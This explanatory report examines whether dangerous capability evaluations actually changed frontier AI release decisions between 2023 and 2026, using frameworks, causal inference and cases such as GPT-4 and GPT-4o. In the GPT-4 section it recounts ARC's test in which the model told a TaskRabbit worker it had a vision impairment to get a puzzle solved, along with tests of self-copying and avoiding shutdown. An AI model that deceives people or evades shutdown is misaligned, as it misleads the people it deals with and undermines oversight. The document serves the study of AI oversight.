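# Whether dangerous capability evaluations have changed frontier AI release decisions, 2023 to 2026

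## What the tests measure and which decisions they are meant to guide

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The companies that build them, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, run dangerous capability evaluations, which test for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Developers usually publish the results at launch in a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from the model: training it to refuse certain requests, filters that catch misuse, checks on who holds an account, and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

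The companies say that the results guide what they release. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written partly by staff of all three companies, describes how that should work. The paper covers harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the time, testers had found nothing that called for action. ARC Evals, a non-profit team that later became METR, had examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release and concluded that the versions it saw lacked the dangerous abilities it was testing for. In September 2023, Alaga and Schuett pointed out in *Coordinated pausing* that nobody had settled what a developer should do if a test did find such abilities. The companies addressed this with safety frameworks, which are published policies that link test results to required safeguards or limits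 on release.

### How the tests work

Suppose the worry is that a chatbot could help a beginner make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) contains a sketch of a simple trial. Undergraduates with some coursework in biology write instructions for developing a dangerous agent, one group using a search engine and another using a search engine plus a GPT model. The testers then compare the two sets of instructions for accuracy, completeness and innovation. What matters is the gap between the groups, known as uplift:

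*uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it*

Someone with written instructions may still be unable to build a weapon. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a more demanding trial in which novices simulate the core steps of an attack, again with and without the model. Such trials are slow and expensive, and one with too few participants can miss a real effect by chance. Developers therefore often start with cheaper checks. They compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe, or test for one skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts regard as the bottleneck for an attacker.

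The size of the uplift also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) measured risk against a baseline of search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' language models because comparison with a rival's dangerous model would make Anthropic's own model look harmless. OpenAI later fixed its baseline for biology at the tools available in 2021.

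To test hacking ability, testers use capture-the-flag contests, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable machine and retrieves a hidden piece of text as proof. In a design OpenAI sketched in 2023, human contestants play with help from a model that can run commands on the machine, and testers measure how much their scores rise. Testers can also have the model play alone, which addresses a separate concern about attacks that need no skilled operator. Scoring is easy because the player either finds the text or does not. But a practice machine differs from a company network with people defending it, so a high score is only indirect evidence of what would happen there.

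In both fields, testers need a version of the model that does not refuse, or they will mistake a refusal for ignorance. They must also draw out everything the model can do, using tools, tailored prompts and sometimes extra training, because a thief who stole the weights would do the same. Even then, a test can show that a dangerous ability is present but cannot rule one out, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities.

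Alignment evaluations measure how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives users or resists being shut down. Two models might be equally able to break into a network, but one does so only when asked and the other does so unprompted. They would get the same score on a capability test, and only an alignment evaluation could reveal the difference.

In a safeguard test, by contrast, people try to get past the refusals and filters that will be in place when customers use the model. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for world-class experts to spend at least many dozens of hours per topic on this before the release of a sufficiently dangerous model. Shevlane and colleagues had treated resistance to malicious users as part of alignment, but developers have since separated the two. OpenAI now writes one report on capabilities and another on safeguards.

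*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains how capability and safeguard test results should together guide release decisions. If a model has no dangerous abilities, a company may be able to release it even with weak refusals, though the weakness is a warning for later models. If the abilities are dangerous and the refusals strong, the company may be able to offer the model through its own servers but should not publish the weights, because anyone who has them can train the refusals away. If the abilities are dangerous and the refusals weak, the company should not release the model in any form until the safeguards improve. The paper found, however, that companies rarely tested models both with and without safeguards, and that Google's dangerous capability tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards.

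### The decisions, from training to withdrawal

The earliest decision is whether to continue training. Shevlane and colleagues wanted worrying results to delay a planned training run or pause a current one while researchers studied the cause, changed the method or settled for a weaker model. In 2023, Anthropic committed to test every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. It aimed to set its tests to trigger about a sixfold increase in effective compute before a model became dangerous, so that training could continue safely during testing.

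A company can use a trained model internally before releasing it to customers, and the first frameworks differed in how they treated this use. Anthropic's rules for its more dangerous class of model covered both internal and external use, and required the company to keep logs for at least 30 days. In 2023, OpenAI defined deployment as release for external impact, so internal use fell under its rules on security and further development instead.

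Instead of releasing a model publicly or withholding it, a developer could restrict access to chosen organisations or vetted users. Anthropic gave the example of biology capabilities useful in cancer research, which it might open to a small group of vetted researchers. OpenAI counted restricting access to trusted parties as a possible safeguard in itself, so it could still provide a model too dangerous for the public to selected customers without breaking its framework.

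General release makes the model available to the public or to any paying customer. At this stage, Shevlane and colleagues wanted test results to inform both whether to release the model and which protections to attach. They expected testing to continue after release, since users find methods that testers missed. Anthropic said that if a released model proved able to pass dangerous capability tests it had earlier failed, the company would stop supplying new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that it would seldom need to withdraw a model outright. Alaga and Schuett noted that none of this is possible for a model with published weights, because the developer no longer controls access.

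Under the first frameworks, the developer makes all of these decisions. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI's 2023 framework also allowed the leadership to decide without the committee. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer was to make sure the company kept its commitments and to report each quarter to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of its governing bodies. If a model became more capable during training than its safety level allowed, the chief executive and the head of information security were to meet immediately and consider deleting the weights. Google DeepMind's first framework did not name a decision-maker.

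Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, object to the whole arrangement. They contrast it with food and medicines law, which does not let manufacturers be the sole judges of their own products' safety.

### What the first frameworks promised

None of the early promises to stop depended on danger alone. Each applied when a model's dangerous abilities had outrun the safeguards.

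Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. The company would pause scaling, delay deployment, or both, whenever its capacity to build stronger models "outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" for the relevant level. However, if analysis showed that a test had been too cautious, Anthropic could write a new one and resume training. It could also loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly scaling up its own models, after consulting governments.

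OpenAI's framework followed on 18 December 2023. It graded models as low, medium, high or critical in each of four fields: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Each model was graded before and after safeguards, and the deployment rule used the second grade: "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed." A model that still scored critical after safeguards could not be developed further, except to make it safer.

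Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, contained the loosest condition. If a model reached the test thresholds before suitable safeguards were ready, the company would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". More precise tests counted as an additional protocol, so the company could respond to a worrying result by developing a better test instead of pausing. The framework was also not yet in operation when it was published, and the company aimed to implement it by early 2025.

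A few days later, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and China's Zhipu, as well as the three already named. Each company agreed to define thresholds of intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk below them. This wording is the most absolute of the four, but the commitments were voluntary and the companies chose the thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate".

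METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published frameworks, nine with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised theirs. Under any of the original versions, a company that built adequate safeguards in time would never have to stop, however dangerous the model. The tests could therefore have had a large effect on a company's safeguards without leading it to cancel a single launch.

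### ASL-3, High, Critical and the early-warning alert

Each framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must act. The table lists the thresholds that matter most in the later record, using Anthropic's 2023 definitions, OpenAI's from 2025 and Google DeepMind's from 2024.

| Level | Ability that triggers it | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-2 (Anthropic) | Early signs of dangerous ability, but too unreliable, or too little better than a search engine, to raise the risk much | Refusal training, misuse filters, ordinary good security |
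| ASL-3 (Anthropic) | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of the ability to replicate autonomously | Security that can stop most non-state thieves; expert red-teaming (attempts to draw out harmful help) and automatic misuse detection before deployment |
| High (OpenAI) | Meaningful help to a novice in making a known biological or chemical threat, or automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Strong security during development; safeguards against misuse before external release |
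| Critical (OpenAI) | Help to an expert in creating a highly dangerous new agent, or unaided discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems | Safeguards during development; a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate standards |
| Early-warning alert (Google DeepMind) | A pass on tests set some distance below a Critical Capability Level, the company's term for its danger threshold | A response plan; the hold or additional protocols if safeguards are not ready |

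Strictly speaking, an ASL is a set of protections, although people also use "an ASL-3 model" to mean a model with abilities that call for those protections. The difference matters because a company can apply ASL-3 protections before it has established that a model needs them. By 2025 Anthropic had made the weapons threshold more specific, defining it as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy weapons of mass destruction.

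The meaning of High changed too. In 2023, OpenAI could not release a model that still scored High after safeguards. Since April 2025, High has referred to the model's underlying ability, and OpenAI may release a High model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Critical is more restrictive because it also applies during training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a model at the Critical level for cyber as one that, given suitable tools and access, can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing it at every stage. Astra was the first model OpenAI gave that label.

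Google's wording can be confusing, because a model "passes" an early-warning test by doing well at something dangerous. An alert means the model may reach the danger threshold before the next round of tests. Google DeepMind planned to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. When Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the cyber alert in 2025, Google reported that it had sped up its work on safeguards because a later revision might cross the threshold, in a passage that Newman and colleagues quote.

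### The question in exact form

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) illustrates why a claim that an evaluation changed a decision must identify the decision, the earlier plan and the cause. In August 2026 the company disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The decision and much of the earlier plan are clear, but the cause is harder to isolate because OpenAI cited both preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical and a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

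In other cases, outsiders don't know what the developer had planned. Shevlane and colleagues advised developers not to promise customers or investors that a model would appear on a given date, so that a bad result could still change the schedule. The advice is sensible, but if a company follows it, outsiders have no announced date from which to measure a delay. Judging whether tests affected a model's release therefore requires knowing which decision changed, which test result changed it, and what the developer had planned before that result arrived.

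## How to tell whether a test changed a decision or only approved it

A test result influenced a decision if the developer would have decided differently without it. Suppose a company launches a model on 1 May with a new filter that blocks questions about viruses. To find out whether a biology test caused the filter, an observer would need to know what the company would have done if nobody had run the test. The test had influence if the company would have released the model without the filter. If the company would have released it on the same date with the same filter, the decision was a ratification, meaning the company used the result only to approve what it was going to do anyway.

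A test changed a decision if the developer would have decided differently without it, but nobody can observe what would have happened. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, after work by Rubin in 1974 and by Holland in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). The textbook section *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of a patient called Joyce, who has the standard treatment and lives for another four years. She would have died after one year with the new surgery, but her doctors never learn this. Medical researchers can at least compare large groups of patients. Developers don't release matched pairs of tested and untested frontier models, so outsiders have to infer a test's effect from the evidence available about each decision.

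Under this definition, a company that would cancel a launch after a bad result can look identical from outside to one that would launch regardless. If both get a good result and launch on schedule, both cases count as ratification. Only a bad result would reveal the difference, so it matters a great deal whether a developer has said in advance what a bad result would be.

### What counts as an effect

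Researchers who evaluate schools and government programmes have argued about this for decades. *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use* (Alkin and King, 2016) recounts a distinction that Donald Pelz drew in 1978. Use of evidence is instrumental if it persuades an official to choose option A rather than option B. It is conceptual if the official had already chosen B and the evidence strengthens that belief, and symbolic if the evidence helps the official justify B to a committee or the public. By this distinction, a test changed a release decision if its use was instrumental, and only approved the decision if its use was conceptual or symbolic.

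Alkin and King also describe a 1987 dispute between Carol Weiss and Michael Quinn Patton over how often people used evaluations. Weiss looked for cases where the evaluation was the only basis for a decision, or at least the overriding one. Patton accepted much looser forms of influence. Alkin attributed the disagreement to the kinds of programmes they had studied. Weiss worked on large, politically charged programmes, and Patton on small local ones, where people were more often adjusting a programme than deciding whether to keep it.

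A frontier release involves deciding whether to launch the model and which safeguards to add. Someone who counts only cancelled launches will find much less influence from testing than someone who also counts new filters, so it helps to separate the different effects.

| Effect | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Reporting only | Publishes the result and proceeds as planned |
| Safeguards added | Launches with filters, refusal training, account checks or security that the model would otherwise have lacked |
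| Access limited | Gives the model or feature only to chosen organisations or vetted users |
| Launch delayed | Releases the model later than planned |
| Launch cancelled | Drops the planned release of that model |
| Training changed | Pauses, shortens or redesigns training |

One case can involve several effects. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and gave access to selected technology partners instead of the public. This counts as limited access, even if the results also changed other things. The table's order is only a rough guide to severity, since a two-day delay may burden a company less than running filters for a year does.

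The scale also doesn't identify what caused a change. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to poor results on alignment tests. The cancellation was a large effect, but this account doesn't show that a dangerous capability evaluation caused it.

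### Process tracing

Political scientists face a similar difficulty in explaining a single war or election, and many use a method called process tracing. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as systematically examining diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. The investigator first describes the situation carefully at several points in time, then checks whether the sequence fits each explanation. Collier sets out four tests, adapted from Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett. The examples in the table apply these tests to the claim that a biology evaluation caused a new filter.

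| Test | If the claim passes | If the claim fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible | The company announced the filter soon after the test |
| Hoop | Survives, but without confirmation | Eliminated | The people who ordered the filter had the result before they ordered it |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat weaker | A dated memo orders the filter and gives the result as the reason |
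| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, with rival claims eliminated | Eliminated | Complete minutes show that leaders planned to launch without the filter until they saw the result |

BetterEvaluation, which publishes guidance on evaluation methods, notes that doubly decisive evidence is rarely available. Collier also warns against treating the categories rigidly, because the same evidence may count for more or less depending on what the investigator already knows.

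Even the simple hoop test in the table needs care, because the date on a system card is not the date of the test. When Fortune (2025) asked about the missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and the report was forthcoming. If that is right, the results existed in time to affect the launch, although the public could not yet read them. The relevant date is when the results reached the people making the decision. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that developers report a timeline from test to release, including who received the results at each stage.

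*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, recommends that developers state how long the relevant staff had to consider the results. In its invented example, testing ends on 23 December, the team discusses the results for two weeks in January, and the model is released on 25 January. It notes that some real teams have had only hours or days. A team with two days could still hold back a launch, but it could hardly build and test a new safeguard.

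### The clues

Launch dates are the easiest evidence to check but among the weakest. If a developer names a date before the results arrive and then keeps it, the results caused no delay, but they may still have led to a filter or a narrower release. A kept date is therefore fairly common even when a test changed the decision. When the test only approved the decision, a kept date is expected unless something unrelated goes wrong. A delay after a worrying result suggests that the test changed the decision, though software projects often run late for ordinary reasons. If a company cancels a launch before announcing it, there is no date to check.

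A close match between a test's finding and the developer's change is much better evidence that the test had an influence. If testers discover that a model gives unusually good advice on one step in growing a virus, and the developer then trains it to refuse questions about that step, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the test only approved a decision already made, the safeguards would more probably be general ones, carried over from the previous model or already scheduled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, identified safety issues before release that developers then addressed. This suggests that testing influenced safeguards, but it does not show that the launches were ever in doubt, and "safety issues" could mean holes in existing safeguards as well as dangerous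 abilities.

A commercial sacrifice is stronger evidence that a test changed a decision, because developers have strong reasons to launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes them as pursuing capability, speed and market position while also deciding when their own systems are too risky to release. A company that treats the test as a formality will tend to choose responses that sacrifice little, such as an extra paragraph in the system card or a filter that few customers notice. It is harder to explain why a company would give up revenue, or let a competitor launch first, unless the result worried its leaders. But the sacrifice has to be weighed against any benefits to the company, since withholding a model can free up scarce computing power and generate headlines about how powerful the model must be.

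A written rule is useful evidence if it predates the result and leaves little room for judgement. Amazon's framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, has senior leaders review the safeguard test report "as part of a go/no-go decision". Either decision would comply with that rule, so an outsider can learn almost nothing from compliance about whether the test influenced the release. A numerical limit is more informative because outsiders can see when a company breaks it. xAI set a limit for its models on MASK, a test of honesty, and then released Grok Code Fast 1 with a score of 71.9%, which broke the limit. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a newsletter article, reports xAI's justification that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. If a company reinterprets a rule to allow a launch, rather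 than changing the launch to comply, the test has only ratified the decision. MASK is an alignment evaluation, but a company could reinterpret a capability threshold in the same way.

Companies can also rewrite their rules. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to restore the pause commitments it weakened in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. Firmer rules would make it easier to tell whether a test result had constrained the company.

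Insiders can sometimes reveal what a company planned before the test result came in, which the public record lacks. If the test changed the decision, a good witness should be able to describe the original plan, the finding and when the leadership changed course. If the test only confirmed the decision, staff might recall that the results arrived after the company had set the date, or that nobody acted on a warning. Neither account is neutral, since a company gains from looking careful and a former employee may have a grievance. Outside testers have less at stake but often see only their own results, not the discussion that followed. After OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said that outsiders needed a way to determine how the company had reached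 it.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers publish any notable internal disagreement. In their invented example, three of eight team members object to a model's risk rating. An outside panel backs the majority by two to one, and the leadership keeps the rating but adds monitoring and brings forward the next round of tests. A reader of such a record could trace the monitoring to a dispute about the results.

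### Rival explanations

A costly change that follows a worrying test result may have another cause. A company that is short of computing power will probably restrict all heavy users, including harmless ones, and relax the limits when new data centres open. A restriction prompted by a hacking test will probably apply mainly to hacking and to unvetted users, and ease as safeguards improve. A company that mainly wants publicity will probably advertise the model's power but stay vague about what the test found. Competition might explain a delay that ends as soon as a rival launches, with no new safeguard in place. Legal pressure tends to produce changes that apply in particular countries or begin when a law takes effect. After an incident, a company will most likely fix whatever went wrong, even if no test had covered it.

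These causes can also combine. In a 2019 addendum to the process-tracing article, Collier credits Sherry Zaks with the point that rival explanations are not always mutually exclusive. This creates a problem for the counterfactual definition. Suppose a hacking test and a chip shortage would each have been enough to make a company restrict a model. Removing either one would not have prevented the restriction, so neither counts as the cause under that definition, yet it would be odd to conclude that the test played no part. OpenAI's training pause in August 2026, which had two stated causes, may be such a case. If so, outsiders can say at most that the test might have been sufficient, since nobody has shown that it was necessary.

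### A worked example

Collier's addendum also recommends later work, including a 2015 paper by Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs, that replaces the pass-or-fail categories with degrees of support. It relies on Bayes' rule, which tells an observer how far to revise a belief when new evidence comes in:

*posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of the evidence under influence ÷ chance of the evidence under ratification)*

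All the numbers that follow are inventions. Before examining a particular launch, an observer thinks ratification three times as likely as influence, which gives prior odds of 1 to 3, or a 25% chance that a test result changed something about the release. The model then comes out on its announced date. Suppose that 50% of influenced releases keep their date, because many of them gain a safeguard instead of a delay. Suppose also that 80% of ratified releases keep theirs, with the rest slipping for engineering reasons. Then:

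*posterior odds = 1/3 × 0.5/0.8 = 5/24*

Odds of 5 to 24 are a chance of about 17%, so the kept date has made influence only a little less likely. If the date had slipped, the odds would have been 1/3 × 0.5/0.2 = 5/6, a chance of about 45%, and the observer would still have thought ratification slightly more likely.

Now suppose the observer learns that the on-time model has a new filter that closely matches a test finding. Suppose also that, among releases that keep their date, such a filter appears in 40% of influenced cases and 5% of ratified ones. It is then eight times as likely in an influenced case, which more than offsets the evidence from the unchanged date. The odds of influence rise from 5/24 to 5/3, a probability of about 63%.

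The answer depends on how the observer words the hypothesis. If the hypothesis had been that the result delayed the launch, a launch on the planned date would have had zero probability under it, and no filter could have changed that. This zero is the numerical equivalent of failing a hoop test. An observer also can't simply repeat the calculation for a series of launches by one company, because the launches are not independent.

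In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist applied similar reasoning to the alignment evidence in an Anthropic system card, and wondered whether a company that had wrongly cleared a deceptive model for release would publish much the same card. The more similar the two cards would be, the closer the ratio in Bayes' rule is to one, and the less the card should change a reader's mind.

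### What would have changed the conclusion

A developer could make its report much more informative by stating which results would have changed its conclusion. The STREAM standard asks for this as a minimum, and gives full credit only if the report also says whether the developer registered those conditions beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a company sends five conditions to the British and American testing bodies before testing begins. They include beating the average human expert on at least two benchmarks and raising novices' success by at least 30 percentage points. If the model meets three of the five, the company should raise its risk rating. Outsiders could then compare the results with the conditions, and the company would find it harder to change the threshold after seeing the scores.

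Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports gave concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusion about the model's abilities. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally, but readers could not tell what combination of scores would have led to a different rating. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, so they ask for an indicative list of such conditions, which a company could later revise, rather than a binding formula. They also caution that three reports from one spring may not represent the industry, and that reporting seemed to be getting more detailed.

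Two of their examples show why the omission matters. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. In OpenAI's o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test with a single correct answer per question. On the harder version that the test's makers later recommended, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling, and a test that cannot detect an improvement is unlikely to change a decision about the improved model.

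Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, reached a harsher verdict on the same three companies. For instance, OpenAI reported that o3 matched or outperformed human experts on most biology tests, but did not explain why it still thought the model fell short of the danger threshold. Stein-Perlman did not expect test results to have much effect on safeguards, training or deployment. That forecast was reasonable given the reports available then, but it predates the 2026 cases. More recent reviews have also examined only the companies' documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the transparency and verifiability of that card with those of earlier ones and of cards from OpenAI and Google. A report can be transparent and verifiable even if the company made the decision it describes before testing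 began.

### Safeguards built before the result

Suppose a developer expects its next model to cross a biological danger threshold in six months, so it hires specialists, builds filters and tightens security. The model crosses the threshold and launches on the planned date with these safeguards in place. The test result does not change the launch, but without the prospect of the test, the company might never have spent money on the safeguards. A count of delayed or cancelled launches would miss this anticipation effect.

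Evaluation researchers call a similar effect "process use", meaning change that comes from going through an evaluation rather than from its findings. Alkin and King give the example of staff who learn what the evaluators plan to measure and notice a weakness in their own programme before anyone has collected data. To account for this effect in a frontier model release, an observer has to imagine what the company would have done with no testing programme or thresholds at all, not just without one test result.

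McCaslin and colleagues include an example of preparing early for a threshold in their sample text. The fictional developer finds its model below the highest risk tier but expects users to improve its performance by a factor of about 1.3 within three or four months. It therefore applies the higher tier's monitoring from the day of release and warns that its next model will probably cross the threshold. Google DeepMind prepared early in a real case when it sped up its work on safeguards after the Gemini 2.5 Pro cyber alert.

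A company could claim that it added almost any safeguard because it anticipated test results. To be credible, the claim needs dated evidence that spending rose after an earlier model came close to a threshold, or after the company adopted a framework that required those specific safeguards. The new safeguards should also be mostly in the fields that the tests cover. If they were already on the product schedule, or large customers had demanded them, the tests probably made little difference. A rival with similar products but no thresholds is a useful but inexact comparison.

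A company that expects an unwelcome score might also undermine safety by choosing an easier test or training the model specifically to do well on the existing one. After the dispute over Grok Code Fast 1, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a MASK score of 49%, just inside its limit. The score could reflect an effort to make the model more honest, training aimed narrowly at the test, or luck. Distinguishing these explanations would require evidence about the training or results from an honesty test that xAI had not prepared for.

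## Launches that came before testing was finished or published

Critics have accused several developers of launching frontier models before safety testing was complete. The accusation can mean that the developer never ran a test, tested an earlier version of the model, or ran the tests but had not published the results. In the first case, the missing test cannot have influenced the launch. In the second, testing could have had a large influence because the developer still had time to retrain the model, but it may have missed abilities that the final version gained later. In the third, the results may have been decisive or irrelevant, and readers cannot tell which from the date of the report.

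### GPT-4 and its early use in Bing

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI launched it in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the system card, the company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before the launch. It recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields from nuclear risk to law, to probe the model for dangerous behaviour. No developer had yet published a safety framework, so OpenAI had no threshold that required it to act on the experts' findings.

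Testers put the same questions about weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and in some cases GPT-4 shortened the research by several hours without a loss of accuracy. But its longer answers were often vague or wrong, and the testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. Security specialists found that it could explain some software flaws but was poor at writing code to exploit them.

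OpenAI reports that it used the experts' observations to retrain GPT-4 and improve its monitoring. The launch version refused requests that an early version had answered, including one about making a dangerous chemical at home. The testing plausibly influenced the safeguards, but the evidence comes from OpenAI alone, and the company would probably have trained GPT-4 to refuse some of these requests anyway.

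Outsiders cannot tell whether a dangerous capability result delayed the model, because OpenAI had announced no earlier launch date. OpenAI says it took six months to launch the model partly because it was worried about "acceleration risk", the risk that the launch would push rivals into a race and lower safety standards. It asked forecasters with good track records how to reduce that risk, and they predicted that waiting another six months would help. OpenAI launched without the extra wait.

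The best-known test of GPT-4 came from METR, then a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC tested whether the model could copy itself to new servers, acquire money and avoid being shut down without human help. It connected GPT-4 to a program that let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included a phishing attack against a particular person and setting up another language model on a new server. In one trial, the model needed a worker from TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

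The earlier versions of GPT-4 that ARC tested could manage parts of this work but were ineffective at the whole. ARC never tested the version that OpenAI launched. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that this version accepted longer inputs and was better at solving problems, both of which were relevant to what had limited the earlier versions. ARC also couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks). Barnes writes in *Crash Testing GPT-4* that the team tried to compensate by choosing the best of several outputs or correcting certain mistakes by hand. According to the system card, "a reliable judgement" of the launched model's abilities in this area would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, but OpenAI launched GPT-4 before ARC had done either.

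METR has since said that it did not audit GPT-4. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it describes the work as an informal pilot under a non-disclosure agreement, without any "formal expectation it would inform deployment decisions". The result was reassuring and there is no sign that it changed the launch, so the pilot more likely ratified OpenAI's release decision than influenced it, though a bad result might have alarmed the company's leaders.

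OpenAI tested the launch version itself on 10 March 2023, four days before the launch, having already tested several similar versions. Experts who examined early versions gave OpenAI months to train new refusals, but a test four days before launch, though it covers the right model, leaves time for little more than deciding whether to proceed or wait. Developers can make clear which version they tested. In its card for Grok 4.5, a much later model, xAI states that its results come from the final deployed version unless it says otherwise.

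OpenAI's 98-page report on GPT-4 was available on 14 March 2023, the day of the launch (Willison, 2023). But members of the public were already using the model. Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, had launched a new version of its Bing search engine in February, and Microsoft (2023) lists GPT-4 among the technologies behind it. Barnes argued that giving a model to early customers could be almost as risky as giving it to everyone. If so, the important date for a safety test is the date of first use, which may be well before the official launch.

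A more serious allegation is that in an earlier test, in 2022, Microsoft put GPT-4 into Bing for users in India without clearance from the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI. The board, whose processes Microsoft dates to 2021, was meant to review models that crossed agreed capability thresholds before they were first released or used in other products. The allegation comes from a 2026 New Yorker investigation, which Madhyamam summarises in *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

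Microsoft initially denied that the Indian tests used GPT-4, but later confirmed that they did. The confusion may have arisen partly because Microsoft had tested chatbots in India for years. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* quotes a company statement that the tests began in late 2020 with "earlier models". Fortune (2023) reported that Indian users had apparently encountered the Bing chatbot months before its public launch, but their accounts alone could not show which model they were using.

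OpenAI's directors seem to have known little about the test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, recounts that Altman, the chief executive, did not tell them about it. In winter 2022, he had told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the Indian deployment as one of the red flags that led the directors to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023. Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* covers what appears to be a separate dispute. In a deposition played at a 2026 trial, Murati, a former chief technology officer, said Altman had been untruthful about whether a new model needed the joint board's review.

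OpenAI had been testing GPT-4 since August 2022, but if these accounts are right, Microsoft gave the model to users in India before the board responsible for weighing the evidence had approved it. In that case, the board's review cannot have influenced that deployment, although it may have influenced later ones.

### GPT-4o's week of testing

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its safety framework. In a Washington Post story republished by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the new tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The Post also reported that testers compressed the work into a single week despite complaints from employees, and that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. One of the three people said this was "prior to knowing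 if it was safe to launch".

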